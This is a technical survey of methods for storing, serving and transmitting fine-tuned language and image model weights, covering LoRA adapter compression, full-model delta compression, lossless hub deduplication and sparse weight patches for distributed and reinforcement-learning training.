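Loading an adapter can take far longer than Punica's 2 milliseconds. In *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed data from Alibaba's commercial image-generation service for November and December 2024. The mean delay across 27,415 loads was 4.4 seconds, and 1% of loads took more than 8.2 seconds.

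The two figures probably cover different work. Punica's 2 milliseconds is the time taken to copy an adapter from ordinary memory to accelerator memory, and ComPEFT's loading times cover the same step. A production service may also have to fetch the file from storage and prepare the weights. A smaller file would speed up the transfer but not the other steps, so we can't tell from the total how much compression would help.

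Requests with one adapter took 39.2 seconds on average, and requests without one took 23.6 seconds. The difference is more than three times the average loading delay. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to loading the first adapter and merging its weights into the base model. However, they compared different requests, and those with adapters may also have used slower base models or generated larger images.

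Keeping popular adapters in memory would avoid many of these delays, though rarely used ones would still need loading on request. The most popular 5% of the service's 874 adapters accounted for 53.5% of all uses, while the median adapter appeared only five times. Zhang and colleagues also propose loading adapters together if people often use them together. A list of three likely partners for each adapter covered about 80% of the pairs in held-out requests, but only 1.6% of all requests used more than one adapter.

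### One basis for many adapters

If the adapters were small enough, a server could keep all of them in accelerator memory and avoid loading altogether. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, shrink a collection by storing what its adapters have in common only once. They approximate the change that adapter i makes to a matrix as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

All adapters share the basis formed by U and V, and each has its own small r × r matrix Σᵢ. This method calculates U and V from the adapters, whereas LoRA-XS, which uses a similar formula, takes them from the base model.

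The method searches for the matrices that minimize the total squared difference between the original and reconstructed adapters. It computes the best U for the current V, then the best V for the new U, and repeats this ten times. The best matrix for each adapter is then Σᵢ = UᵀBᵢAᵢV.

For a weight matrix of width 4,096, an ordinary rank-16 adapter needs 131,072 numbers, while a 16 × 16 matrix Σᵢ needs only 256. One basis may not suit a large and varied collection, so the method can divide the adapters into clusters, each with its own U and V. With N adapters and c clusters, the total is

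2 × 4,096 × r × c + N(r² + 1)

The 1 stands for the number that records each adapter's cluster. The following table applies this formula to the researchers' settings for collections of different sizes.

| Adapters | Clusters | Shared rank | Space, measured in ordinary adapters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 32 | 2.1 | 7.5 times |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 6.0 | 11 times |
| 256 | 10 | 16 | 10.5 | 24 times |
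| 512 | 25 | 16 | 26.0 | 20 times |
| 1,024 | 25 | 16 | 27.0 | 38 times |

With 1,024 adapters, the shared matrices take up 93% of the space. Going from 512 to 1,024 adapters therefore adds only as much data as one ordinary adapter.

Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for 1,000 language tasks on Mistral 7B Instruct. The compressed adapters kept at least 99% of the original performance as long as the reconstruction error stayed below 0.6, where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is an empty adapter. The researchers measured performance with Rouge-L, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference. The original adapters raised the average score from 20.6 to 67.8. An empty adapter would therefore have kept only about 30% of the original performance, which makes this test much more informative than ComPEFT's MMLU scores.

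The method depends on the adapters sharing some structure. The paper proves that if n adapters of equal size are completely unrelated, a single basis of rank r leaves an error of at least 1 − r²/n. For 1,024 adapters and rank 16, that is 0.75, well above the 0.6 limit. The real adapters had lower errors than random ones, so they shared some structure.

Part of that shared structure may be the expected answer format. The base model gave the exact reference answer 1.8% of the time on its own and 51.4% of the time with the adapters, and learning to give short answers in the right form could explain much of the improvement. These adapters also all had the same rank and modified the same kinds of matrices. Public adapters vary more, so they may not compress as well.

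With more than 1,000 adapters, the compressed collection handled 1.6 times as many requests per second as vLLM's own adapter support with the same amount of memory, and reached 80% of the speed of serving a single adapter. The test used random adapters, which should make little difference to speed. However, each request produced only ten tokens, and the gain would probably be lower with longer answers because loading adapters would take up a smaller share of the total time.

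The compression helps people who keep many adapters, but someone who downloads only one also needs its cluster's U and V, which at rank 16 are as large as an ordinary rank-16 adapter. An operator must also recalculate the basis from time to time to include new adapters, though the server can run them uncompressed until then.

SALT, a 2026 system described in Kliukovkin's review, trains adapters to share a common component. It keeps that component in memory and loads only a small difference for each user. Contributors must train their adapters in SALT's format, so an operator can't use it for adapters already on a model hub.

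### Generating an adapter when someone needs it

A server can store a program that generates adapters instead of storing each adapter. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that reads a summary of a software repository and outputs a LoRA for that repository. The base model is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model for writing code.

A separate model turns each file into a list of 1,024 numbers. The system combines these lists into a weighted average and a list of the largest values, giving 2,048 numbers for the whole repository, or 8 KB at four bytes each. The generator turns these numbers into one pair of matrices, A and B, for each of the seven kinds of projection, and all 28 layers of the base model share these pairs.

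The generator takes up 679 MB, while an ordinary rank-16 adapter for this model takes up 37 MB. For N repositories, the generator saves space when

679 MB + N × 0.008 MB < N × 37 MB

This first happens at 19 repositories, where the totals are 679 MB and 703 MB. For 1,000 repositories, they are 687 MB and 37 GB, a 54-fold difference.

An operator who adds new repositories also needs to store the model that summarizes files, which has about 0.6 billion weights and takes up 1.2 GB at 16 bits per weight. Including it raises the break-even point to 51 repositories.

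An operator could also save the generated adapters and delete the generator. Each generated adapter is only 1.3 MB because its layers share matrices, so for up to about 520 repositories, storing the adapters takes less space than keeping the generator. Much of the saving over ordinary adapters therefore comes from sharing matrices between layers, which someone could also try when training an adapter directly.

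Hotsko and colleagues tested the adapters on completing assertions, the lines in a software test that state the expected result. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the original code. Code2LoRA-Static generates an adapter from one version of a repository, while Code2LoRA-Evo updates the adapter after each change to the code.

| Test | No adapter | One adapter for all repositories | A trained adapter for each repository | Static | Evo |
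|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version, familiar repositories | 46.8% | 50.4% | 64.0% | 66.2% | – |
| One version, new repositories | 45.7% | 47.4% | – | 63.8% | – |
| Changing code, familiar repositories | 29.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Changing code, new repositories | 31.5% | 55.1% | – | 55.7% | 60.3% |
| Repositories created after 1 April 2025 | 44.6% | 72.3% | – | 72.2% | 74.1% |

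A generated adapter scored 60.6%, compared with 64.2% for a trained one, when the code kept changing and the generator had seen only one version. Updating after each change closed the gap, but the generator this requires takes up 1.4 GB, which doubles the break-even point to about 39 repositories.

Generated adapters were more reliable when a repository had few training examples. On changing code, separately trained adapters made the model worse than no adapter for 10.5% of repositories, compared with less than 2% for adapters from either generator.

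The generators matched individually trained adapters only on repositories that had supplied some of the generators' training examples. On the repositories created after April 2025, the Static version did no better than one ordinary 37 MB adapter shared by all of them. The generator's design also matters. Text2LoRA, an earlier generator that Hotsko and colleagues adapted for this task, scored about the same as no adapter on the single-version tests.

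Training the Static generator took about 17 hours on one accelerator, compared with about six minutes for each ordinary adapter, so the generator starts to save training time at around 170 repositories. Its output fits the matrices of one base model, so an operator who switches to a model with different dimensions must train a new generator.

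## Compressing fully fine-tuned models against their base

Adapters take up very little space on model hubs. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorDex* that fine-tuned models accounted for 99.1% of model storage on Hugging Face by 2025. Most of that space went to complete checkpoints. A full-model delta is as large as a checkpoint before compression, so it saves space only if it compresses well.

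### What the 99.1% includes

The 99.1% figure comes from dividing the hub's models into base models and fine-tuned ones, with no separate category for adapters. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a rough idea of the adapters' share. In a random sample of 1,742 repositories from five model families, adapters under 500 MB made up 22% of the repositories but only 0.1% of the data. The true share is slightly higher, since some adapters are larger, such as 32-bit rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. It must still be tiny, because the other repositories averaged 15 GB each.

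The exact percentage is uncertain because only 25.8% of the hub's 2.75 million repositories had usable information about their base model in March 2026. Forecasts of total storage have been much less reliable. Wang and colleagues expected models alone to pass 1,000 petabytes (PB) by the end of 2025, but Lan and colleagues put the total, including datasets, at about 76 PB.

### One sign per weight

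Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, reduced each entry of a delta to its sign. For each weight matrix, BitDelta replaces the delta Δ with

Δ̂ = α × sign(Δ)

Here sign(Δ) contains +1 for each positive entry and −1 for every other entry, and α is the average magnitude of all the entries, which is the single scale that minimizes the total squared error. A short training run then adjusts the scales to make the compressed model's outputs resemble the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text. This run changes only one number per matrix and takes about ten minutes for a 70-billion-weight model.

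BitDelta makes Llama 2 7B about 10 times smaller, from 13.5 GB to 1.3 GB, and Llama 2 70B about 14 times smaller. (The paper gives 10.9 and 15.4, but it seems to measure the models in decimal gigabytes and the deltas in binary ones.) Storing one bit instead of 16 would make the whole file 16 times smaller, but BitDelta leaves two large layers at 16 bits: the output layer and the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. These layers grow with the vocabulary, so they take up a larger share of some models than of others.

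On Llama 2 7B Chat, the compressed model kept most of the gains from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised the GSM8K score from 13.6 to 22.7, and the compressed model scored 20.2, keeping 73% of the gain. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it kept 94% of the gain. A rank-128 approximation of the delta takes as much space as the signs but reached only 17.8 on GSM8K.

A single scale ignores that fine-tuning may change some rows or columns of a matrix more than others. In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) gave each row or each column its own scale, choosing whichever better reproduced the layer's output. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this increased the file from 2,974 MB to 2,980 MB. The signs take up only 872 MB of that. The rest matches the size of the embedding and output layers at 16 bits, so those layers are the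 first ones to compress for a smaller file.

The extra scales changed average scores very little. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average on five tests rose from 69.95 with BitDelta to 70.23 with the extra scales. It rose from 71.05 to 71.71 for Qwen3-14B and fell from 71.06 to 71.00 for Phi-4-reasoning. These tests cover common sense and school science, which base models already handle well. The Llama model scored higher after compression with either method than before it, much like the adapters that ComPEFT moved back towards their base. Without the base models' scores, we can't tell how much of the fine-tuning survived.

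### More bits for larger singular values

*Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines low-rank approximation with quantization. It uses singular value decomposition to get rank-1 pieces, then stores the two strongest at 8 bits per number, the next 32 at 3 bits, and as many of the others as will fit at 2 bits. It drops the rest.

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 delta has to fit in one-sixteenth of its 16-bit size, or one bit per entry. A rank-1 piece contains 8,192 numbers, so there is room for 128 pieces at 16 bits per number. With Delta-CoMe's mixture, the same space holds 1,002 pieces:

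2 × 8 + 32 × 3 + 968 × 2 = 2,048 = 128 × 16

In an experiment with a mathematics model, Delta-CoMe's mix of precisions scored 53.6 on GSM8K, compared with 43.3 for storing fewer singular vectors, all at 16 bits. Across eight tests of mathematics, code, chat and image understanding, Delta-CoMe averaged 53.2, compared with 53.5 for the uncompressed models, 49.3 for BitDelta and 47.8 for plain low-rank approximation.

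### Signs with a low-rank correction

D-QRELO, a method that Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, introduced, starts with the same signs and average magnitude as BitDelta. It then subtracts this rough copy from the delta and stores a low-rank approximation of what remains:

Δ̂ = α × sign(Δ) + UΣVᵀ

Take this 2 × 2 delta, with entries in thousandths:

| | |
|---|---|
| 11 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 |

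The average magnitude is 4, so before its training step BitDelta approximates both rows as 4 and −4. This leaves errors of 7 and 3 in the first row and −3 and 1 in the second, and their squares add up to 68. The best rank-1 approximation of these errors has 7.2 and 2.4 in the first row and −2.4 and −0.8 in the second. Adding it to BitDelta's approximation reduces the total squared error to 4.

| Method | First row | Second row | Total squared error |
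|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with one scale | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 68 |
| Signs with a scale for each row | 6, −6 | 2, −2 | 52 |
| Signs with one scale and a rank-1 correction | 11.2, −1.6 | 1.6, −4.8 | 4 |

A rank-1 correction to a 2 × 2 matrix takes as many numbers as the matrix, so this example shows the gain in accuracy but no saving in space. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-128 correction takes as much space as the signs, and the whole compressed delta is one-eighth of the original size.

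### Deltas that compress badly

Li and colleagues tested the methods on newer models fine-tuned on much larger datasets. Four of these were versions of Llama and Qwen trained on reasoning written out by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The table shows their scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. BitDelta compressed to one-sixteenth of the original size, and the other two methods to one-eighth.

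| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 44.2 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 45.6 | 8.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.7 | 61.7 | 0 | 47.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3 | 67.5 | 0 | 53.3 | 62.5 |

BitDelta lost all of the gain from fine-tuning in all four cases, and even D-QRELO lost nearly half of it on Llama. Losses were smaller on easier tests. Averaged over twelve results from five other comparisons, including the Qwen3-8B model above, BitDelta lost 56% of the gain, Delta-CoMe 14% and D-QRELO 6%. BitDelta's files were half as large, which accounts for part of the difference.

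Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples, and the average change to a weight rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021 as the number of examples grew. The original tests of the older methods mostly used models with average changes below 0.0008.

Doubling every entry in a delta doubles the approximation errors, so the relative error stays the same. But the base weights have not grown, so the larger errors can do more damage to the network. The deltas from larger training sets also contained more varied values, which makes them harder to encode in few bits.

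Lighter fine-tuning seems to leave deltas that are easier to compress. In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the better of its own answers, with a separate model for each type of task. This raised the average score on three tests from 50.8 to 60.0. Compression with BitDelta kept 75% of that gain, and compression with Delta-CoMe kept 97%. Their own method, SkillZip, scored 59.8, only 0.1 points above Delta-CoMe, but it ran 1.38 times as fast because it computes with short integers.

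SkillZip moves what the fine-tuned models have in common into the base and compresses only the differences. This suits a company that serves all of the models, but someone who wants just one would also have to download the altered base.

### Image models

The ranking of the methods changes for image generators fine-tuned to draw one particular subject. In *Delta-SVD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few photos of each of 30 subjects, such as a backpack or a toy. Delta-SVD keeps the strongest rank-1 components of each layer's delta. It needs neither the photos nor further training, so it also works on old models whose training data is gone.

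The table shows how closely the generated images resemble the photos and the images from the uncompressed model, as measured by a separate vision model. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Form | Size | Match with the photos | Match with the uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete checkpoint | 4,994 MiB | 0.707 | – |
| Delta at 4 bits per entry | 411 MiB | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| Delta-SVD | 151 MiB | 0.695 | 0.809 |
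| Signs with one scale per matrix | 103 MiB | 0.555 | 0.644 |
| Delta-SVD, rank 6 | 13 MiB | 0.677 | 0.775 |
| Delta-SVD, average rank 1 | 5.5 MiB | 0.577 | 0.655 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 6.1 MiB | 0.651 | 0.695 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 3.1 MiB | 0.668 | 0.707 |

For Llama 2 7B Chat, storing the signs of the weight changes worked better than a low-rank approximation of the same size. For the model fine-tuned here on a few photos of one subject, a low-rank approximation an eighth the size of the sign version worked better, although the sign version did not get BitDelta's final training step. Learning one subject probably changes a model in fewer directions than learning to follow instructions does. On average, 19% of the rank-one components contained 90% of the energy in a layer's weight changes.

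The 151 MiB file is 33 times smaller than the complete checkpoint, but that checkpoint uses 32-bit numbers and includes parts that every subject could share. The file is 11 times smaller than a 16-bit copy of the part that fine-tuning changed.

### Lossless compression

A hub can't decide for its users that a slightly worse model is good enough. Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that it considers lossy compression of stored models unacceptable, so their system, ZipLLM, recovers every bit of the original model.

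ZipLLM first removes exact duplicates. A model file consists of tensors, which are named blocks of numbers such as a weight matrix. Fine-tuning sometimes leaves whole tensors unchanged, so ZipLLM computes a short fingerprint of each tensor and stores identical tensors only once. This saved 11.1% of the sample's space. Hugging Face's existing method, which splits files into small chunks without regard to tensors, saved 12.1% but had to track 222 million chunks instead of 452,000 tensors.

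ZipLLM then compares each remaining tensor with the matching one in the base model, using an operation called XOR. XOR gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Here is one weight in a common 16-bit format, with spaces between the sign, the exponent and the fraction:

| | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.02002 | 0 01111001 0100100 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.02026 | 0 01111001 0100110 |
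| XOR | | 0 00000000 0000010 |

When fine-tuning changes a weight only slightly, the sign and most of the exponent bits usually stay the same. Applying XOR to the fine-tuned and base weights therefore gives mostly zeros, which an ordinary compression program can shrink. Applying XOR again to that result and the base weight recovers the fine-tuned weight exactly. The method works less well when a small change crosses a power of two. For example, 0.01556 and 0.01563 are neighbouring values in bfloat16, but they differ in eight bits.

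ZipLLM saved 49.5% of the space in the sample of 1,742 repositories, compared with 34.6% for ZipNN, which compresses each model without reference to a base. Savings can be smaller for individual models. According to *ULPack* (2026), FM-Delta, an earlier lossless method, reduced a fine-tuned 32-bit GPT-2 only to 68% of its original size.

### Choosing a base for each tensor

ZipLLM assigns one base to each fine-tuned model, and Lan and colleagues object that this wastes space. Fine-tuned models often descend from other fine-tuned models and may resemble those more than the original pretrained model. Compressing five versions of Qwen2.5-3B against the pretrained model saved 29%, but compressing each version against its best available partner saved 47%.

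The best match can also differ from tensor to tensor. For four randomly chosen tensors in one Qwen model, the closest matches came from four different models. TensorDex therefore chooses a base for each tensor separately. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so the system makes an 8 KB fingerprint of each tensor. It uses the fingerprints to estimate how many bits differ between tensors and predicts how well each pair would compress. If a group of tensors fits its shared base poorly, TensorDex makes one tensor in the group an additional base.

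After removing exact duplicates from a set of 2,890 models, TensorDex saved 70.5% of the remaining space. ZipLLM saved 53.4% on the same models. Better matching accounted for about 12 percentage points of the difference, and a stronger compression program for the other five. Lan and colleagues drew the models from a few large families, where similar models are common, so the saving across a whole hub could be lower.

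These savings help the hub more than its users. If the hub rebuilds a model before sending it, the download is as large as before. If users rebuild it themselves, they also need the base tensors, and a user who has none of those would have to download about 1.3 times the size of the complete model.

### A compressed delta or an adapter

A contributor who has the resources for full fine-tuning could train the whole model and compress its weight changes from the base, or train an adapter of the same file size. The better choice depends largely on that size.

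Li and colleagues found that, at about 2 GB, a D-QRELO delta for Llama 3.1 8B did better on mathematics than a rank-512 LoRA trained on the same data. The full model averaged 75.1 on GSM8K and MATH, the compressed delta 71.1 and the LoRA 62.1. LoRA tends to fall behind when the fine-tuning set is very large, as it was here. However, the paper reports only one learning rate for the LoRA and mentions no search for a better one, so the gap may be overstated.

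The comparison by Shi and colleagues has a similar weakness. With the same total number of parameters, their compressed deltas scored 62.5 on MATH and the LoRAs scored 49.3. But the model had scored 51.9 before any fine-tuning, so the LoRA training made it worse. A well-trained LoRA would probably have come closer to the compressed deltas' score.

At small sizes, training a low-rank adapter works better than fine-tuning the full model and compressing the delta afterwards. When Li and colleagues reduced their full-model delta to a plain low-rank approximation of about the same size as the LoRA, it averaged only 51.8. Among the image models, a 3.1 MiB LoRA also matched the photos better than a 5.5 MiB delta.

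The typical public adapter for Llama 3.1 8B is 168 MB. A delta of that size would have only 0.19 bits for each weight in the seven projections, far less than any method tested on language models above uses. An adapter is therefore better to share if the file has to be this small. It is also better if the training is reinforcement learning or uses a modest set of examples, because LoRA loses little compared with full fine-tuning in those cases.

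A compressed delta is the better choice for a model that someone has already fully fine-tuned, especially if the training data is no longer available. In the image tests, Delta-SVD at 13 MiB reproduced the uncompressed model's images more closely than any LoRA did. Compressed deltas also suit models that have learned from millions of examples, if a file of a gigabyte or more is acceptable. A contributor should test the compressed version on hard tasks before deleting the original.

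Storing 100 variants of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 217 GB as one base and 100 D-QRELO deltas, compared with 1.6 TB as complete copies and 33 GB as one base with typical adapters.

Downloaders can instead use a quantized copy of the fine-tuned model, which takes up about 4.5 GB and needs no base. A 2 GB delta is smaller but needs a 16 GB base, so deltas save space only from the seventh variant onward. If the base is also quantized to 4.5 GB, they save space from the second, but quantizing the base causes some further loss of quality. When Liu and colleagues combined BitDelta with a 4-bit base, the GSM8K score barely changed, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.47 to 6.02 out of 10.

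## Sending updates repeatedly during training

Machines that train a model together have to exchange updates throughout the run, and their total traffic is roughly

traffic = payload × rounds × workers

where the payload is the data one worker sends in one exchange. If 20 workers each upload a typical 168 MB adapter 500 times, they send 1.7 TB, about as much as 100 complete copies of Llama 3.1 8B. A file that is cheap to publish can therefore be expensive to synchronize.

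### Fewer exchanges with DiLoCo

In data-parallel training, the standard method, every worker has a copy of the model and trains on different data. At each step, each worker computes a gradient, which has one number per weight and shows how to change that weight to reduce the loss. All workers then apply the average gradient, so their copies stay identical. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, a gradient of 32-bit numbers takes up 30.5 GB. Workers must send a gradient at every step, which takes four minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

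DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each worker train alone for many steps between exchanges. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, describe one round:

1. All workers start from the same weights and train separately for H steps.
2. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights. The result, called an outer gradient, is a task vector with the signs reversed.
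3. The workers average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two workers change it to 0.90 and 0.96. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.93. DiLoCo's second optimizer uses momentum, which moves the weight further in the direction of recent updates. With a common step size of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, the first round subtracts 0.7 × 1.9 × 0.07 = 0.093, leaving a weight of 0.907.

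With H = 100, the workers send a hundredth of the data. But each exchange still contains the whole model, and all the workers wait for it to finish. Douillard and colleagues therefore split the model into fragments and synchronized them at different times, while training continued in the background. They also sent each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which rounds it to a power of two. In their simulations, workers could spend 95% of their time computing with a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300, depending on model size.

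*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that does not wait for slow or broken machines. A central program combines the fragments that arrive in time and leaves out the rest. The team trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with eight groups of accelerators. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for data-parallel training. After the same fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model did worse on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and better on GSM8K (35.4 against 23.8), so neither method was clearly ahead.

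The team also spread the training of a 12-billion-weight model across the United States. DiLoCo ran about as fast as it did in one data centre, while data-parallel training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for the data-parallel run.

In a test on a 2-billion-weight model, rounding the outer gradients to 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

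These savings suit data centres better than homes. If a 12-billion-weight model is split into 24 equal fragments and the workers synchronize one per step, each worker sends 0.5 billion numbers per step, or 250 MB at 4 bits. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take 100 seconds to send that, whereas the team's bandwidth simulations assume steps of one to five seconds.

H also can't grow indefinitely. The workers' copies drift apart between exchanges, and the averaged update becomes less useful, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026).

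At the extreme, machines exchange nothing until training ends. In *lo-fi* (2022), Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each machine and averaged the copies once at the end. On image classification and on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, the averaged model did about as well as one trained with an exchange at every step. This probably works better for fine-tuning than for pretraining because all copies start from good weights and change little. The traffic is the same as if each machine had published one finished model.

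### The extra traffic in reinforcement learning

RL adds another kind of traffic because the model writes answers during training. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts this writing at over 70% of the running time. Many systems do it on separate machines, called inference workers, which need the new weights each time the trainer updates the model.

Sending a complete checkpoint can take longer than generating answers with it. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate that an 8-billion-weight model, which takes up 16 GB, needs 128 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second, while the inference workers need only about 45 seconds to write their answers. Jiang and colleagues give a transfer time of 87.5 minutes for a trillion-weight model sent between two of Amazon's cloud regions.

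### Updates too small to survive rounding

Most of this data is the same from one step to the next. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared the 16-bit weights before and after each RL step in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and found that on average about 99% had not changed. Their method, PULSE, sends only the weights that changed.

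About 99% of the gradient entries are nonzero, but the resulting weight changes disappear in rounding. The trainer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, for computation. The inference workers use only the rounded weights, so a change affects them only if it alters the rounded value.

Near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.000061 apart, so a weight in the middle of its rounding interval must move by about 0.00003 before its rounded value changes. Adam, the usual optimizer, normally changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, however large the gradient is. These experiments use a learning rate of 0.000003, so the weight would have to move in the same direction for about ten steps. Larger weights take longer because the gaps between bfloat16 values grow with the size of the number.

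If all weights near 0.01 moved by the full learning rate at every step, about 5% would cross a rounding boundary each time. The measured share of 1% suggests most changes are smaller, probably because gradients that keep switching direction partly cancel out in Adam's running average.

The saving therefore depends on a low learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so a stable run stays in the range where most changes disappear. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses a higher learning rate, so a larger share of the weights would change at each step.

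### What a PULSE patch contains

The trainer builds a PULSE patch in four steps:

1. Compare the new weights with the previous version bit by bit, and list the positions that differ.
2. Record the new value at each of these positions.
3. Replace the positions with the gaps between them, as Golomb coding does, because these smaller numbers take fewer bytes.
4. Shrink the result with an ordinary compression program.

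The patch contains new values instead of differences because adding differences could introduce rounding errors, which would build up over many patches. An inference worker copies the new values into place and ends up with exactly the trainer's 16-bit weights.

The size of a patch depends on the share of weights that change. If 1% change, recording which ones takes at least 0.08 bits per weight in the model, and their new 16-bit values take another 0.16. The total is 0.24 bits per weight, 66 times smaller than the full 16 bits. Compression reduces this further because the values are partly predictable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's benchmark, patches were 79 times smaller than a checkpoint on average.

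Their main example is a 7-billion-weight model with a 14 GB checkpoint and a 140 MB patch, a 100-fold reduction. (The model takes up 15.2 GB in decimal units, so the 14 GB is probably in binary units.) Keeping the machines busy 90% of the time requires a connection of about 20 gigabits per second for complete checkpoints and 0.2 for patches, assuming 50 seconds of computing between transfers. Each transfer then takes 5.6 seconds, and 50 / 55.6 is 90%.

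Patches were slightly smaller in real use than in the benchmark, averaging 108 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky trained two 7-billion-weight models, one on mathematics and one on programming, using answers generated on volunteers' machines around the world. The learning rate was a third of the benchmark's, which leaves fewer weights to send. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks. At 400 megabits per second, a worker needed about 4 seconds to download, apply and check a patch, compared with 281 seconds for a complete checkpoint.

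The trainer uploads each patch once to shared storage, and every worker downloads it from there. Adding workers increases the total traffic but not the amount the trainer uploads.

### What happens to withheld changes

PULSE doesn't send changes that are too small to alter a weight's rounded value. These changes add up in the trainer's 32-bit master copy, and when their total is large enough to alter the rounded value, the next patch includes that weight.

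If several trainers work on the same model, no single master copy collects all the small changes. For this case, Miahi and Belilovsky combined the same idea with DiLoCo. Each trainer takes several steps alone, then sends only the entries of its outer gradient that would change a 16-bit weight. It stores the other entries and adds them to its next outer gradient. Suppose a weight must change by 0.00003 to reach the next rounded value, and a trainer changes it by 0.00002 in each round. The trainer sends nothing in the first round and 0.00004 in the second.

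With eight steps between exchanges, this method reduced the payload for a 7-billion-weight model from DiLoCo's 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Data-parallel training would have sent 244 GB over the same eight steps, 138 times the reduced payload. In mathematics tests with four models, accuracy sometimes rose more slowly at first than with ordinary DiLoCo but ended up about the same.

These patches are more than ten times larger than those for inference workers. They contain 32-bit numbers, and about 5% of the entries are large enough to send after eight steps. Waiting longer between exchanges would save more traffic, but the inference workers would write answers with older weights. Llama 3.2 3B training became unstable with more than four steps between exchanges.

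### The same method on larger models

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, tested a similar method on models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Their compressed patches were 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights. They also measured how the number format affects the share of weights that change at each step in a 30-billion-weight model:

| Format | Weights that change per step |
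|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

The same training step thus changes nearly every weight or almost none, depending on the precision at which the recipient sees it.

Time savings were smaller than the reduction in file size. For a 106-billion-weight model on an ordinary network, patches cut the time per synchronization from 45.6 seconds to 2.3, a factor of 20. The gain was smaller on a fast data-centre network. The researchers didn't compress the patches in this test, so compression could probably save more time. For the 671-billion-weight model, they project a cut from nearly five minutes to about 10 seconds.

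Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6% to 1.2% of the weights changed per step in six other models. Their system mostly sends XOR masks, which mark the bits that differ, instead of complete new values. This made patches 38% to 40% smaller in tests where 3% or 5% of the weights changed. But applying an XOR mask twice restores the old weight, so if a transfer fails midway, the next attempt sends complete values, which a worker can safely write twice.

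Ruan and colleagues used patches to run RL over ordinary connections between machines in up to four regions. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion weights and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single-site setup.

### A hundred small patches

One hundred patches of 140 MB add up to 14 GB, the size of a complete checkpoint. A run of 400 steps with a patch after each step would produce 56 GB of patches, as much as four complete checkpoints.

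Each patch only works on the version just before it, so someone who joins late or misses some updates can't use the newest patch alone. PULSE therefore also saves a complete checkpoint every 50 steps. A newcomer downloads the latest checkpoint and up to 49 patches, a total of at most about 19 GB if each patch is 108 MB.

A single patch that covers many steps is smaller than the separate patches combined, because many of the same weights change repeatedly. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 97% of the weights had the same 16-bit value before and after 32 steps. One patch for all 32 steps would therefore list less than 3% of the weights, while 32 separate patches would list about 1% each.

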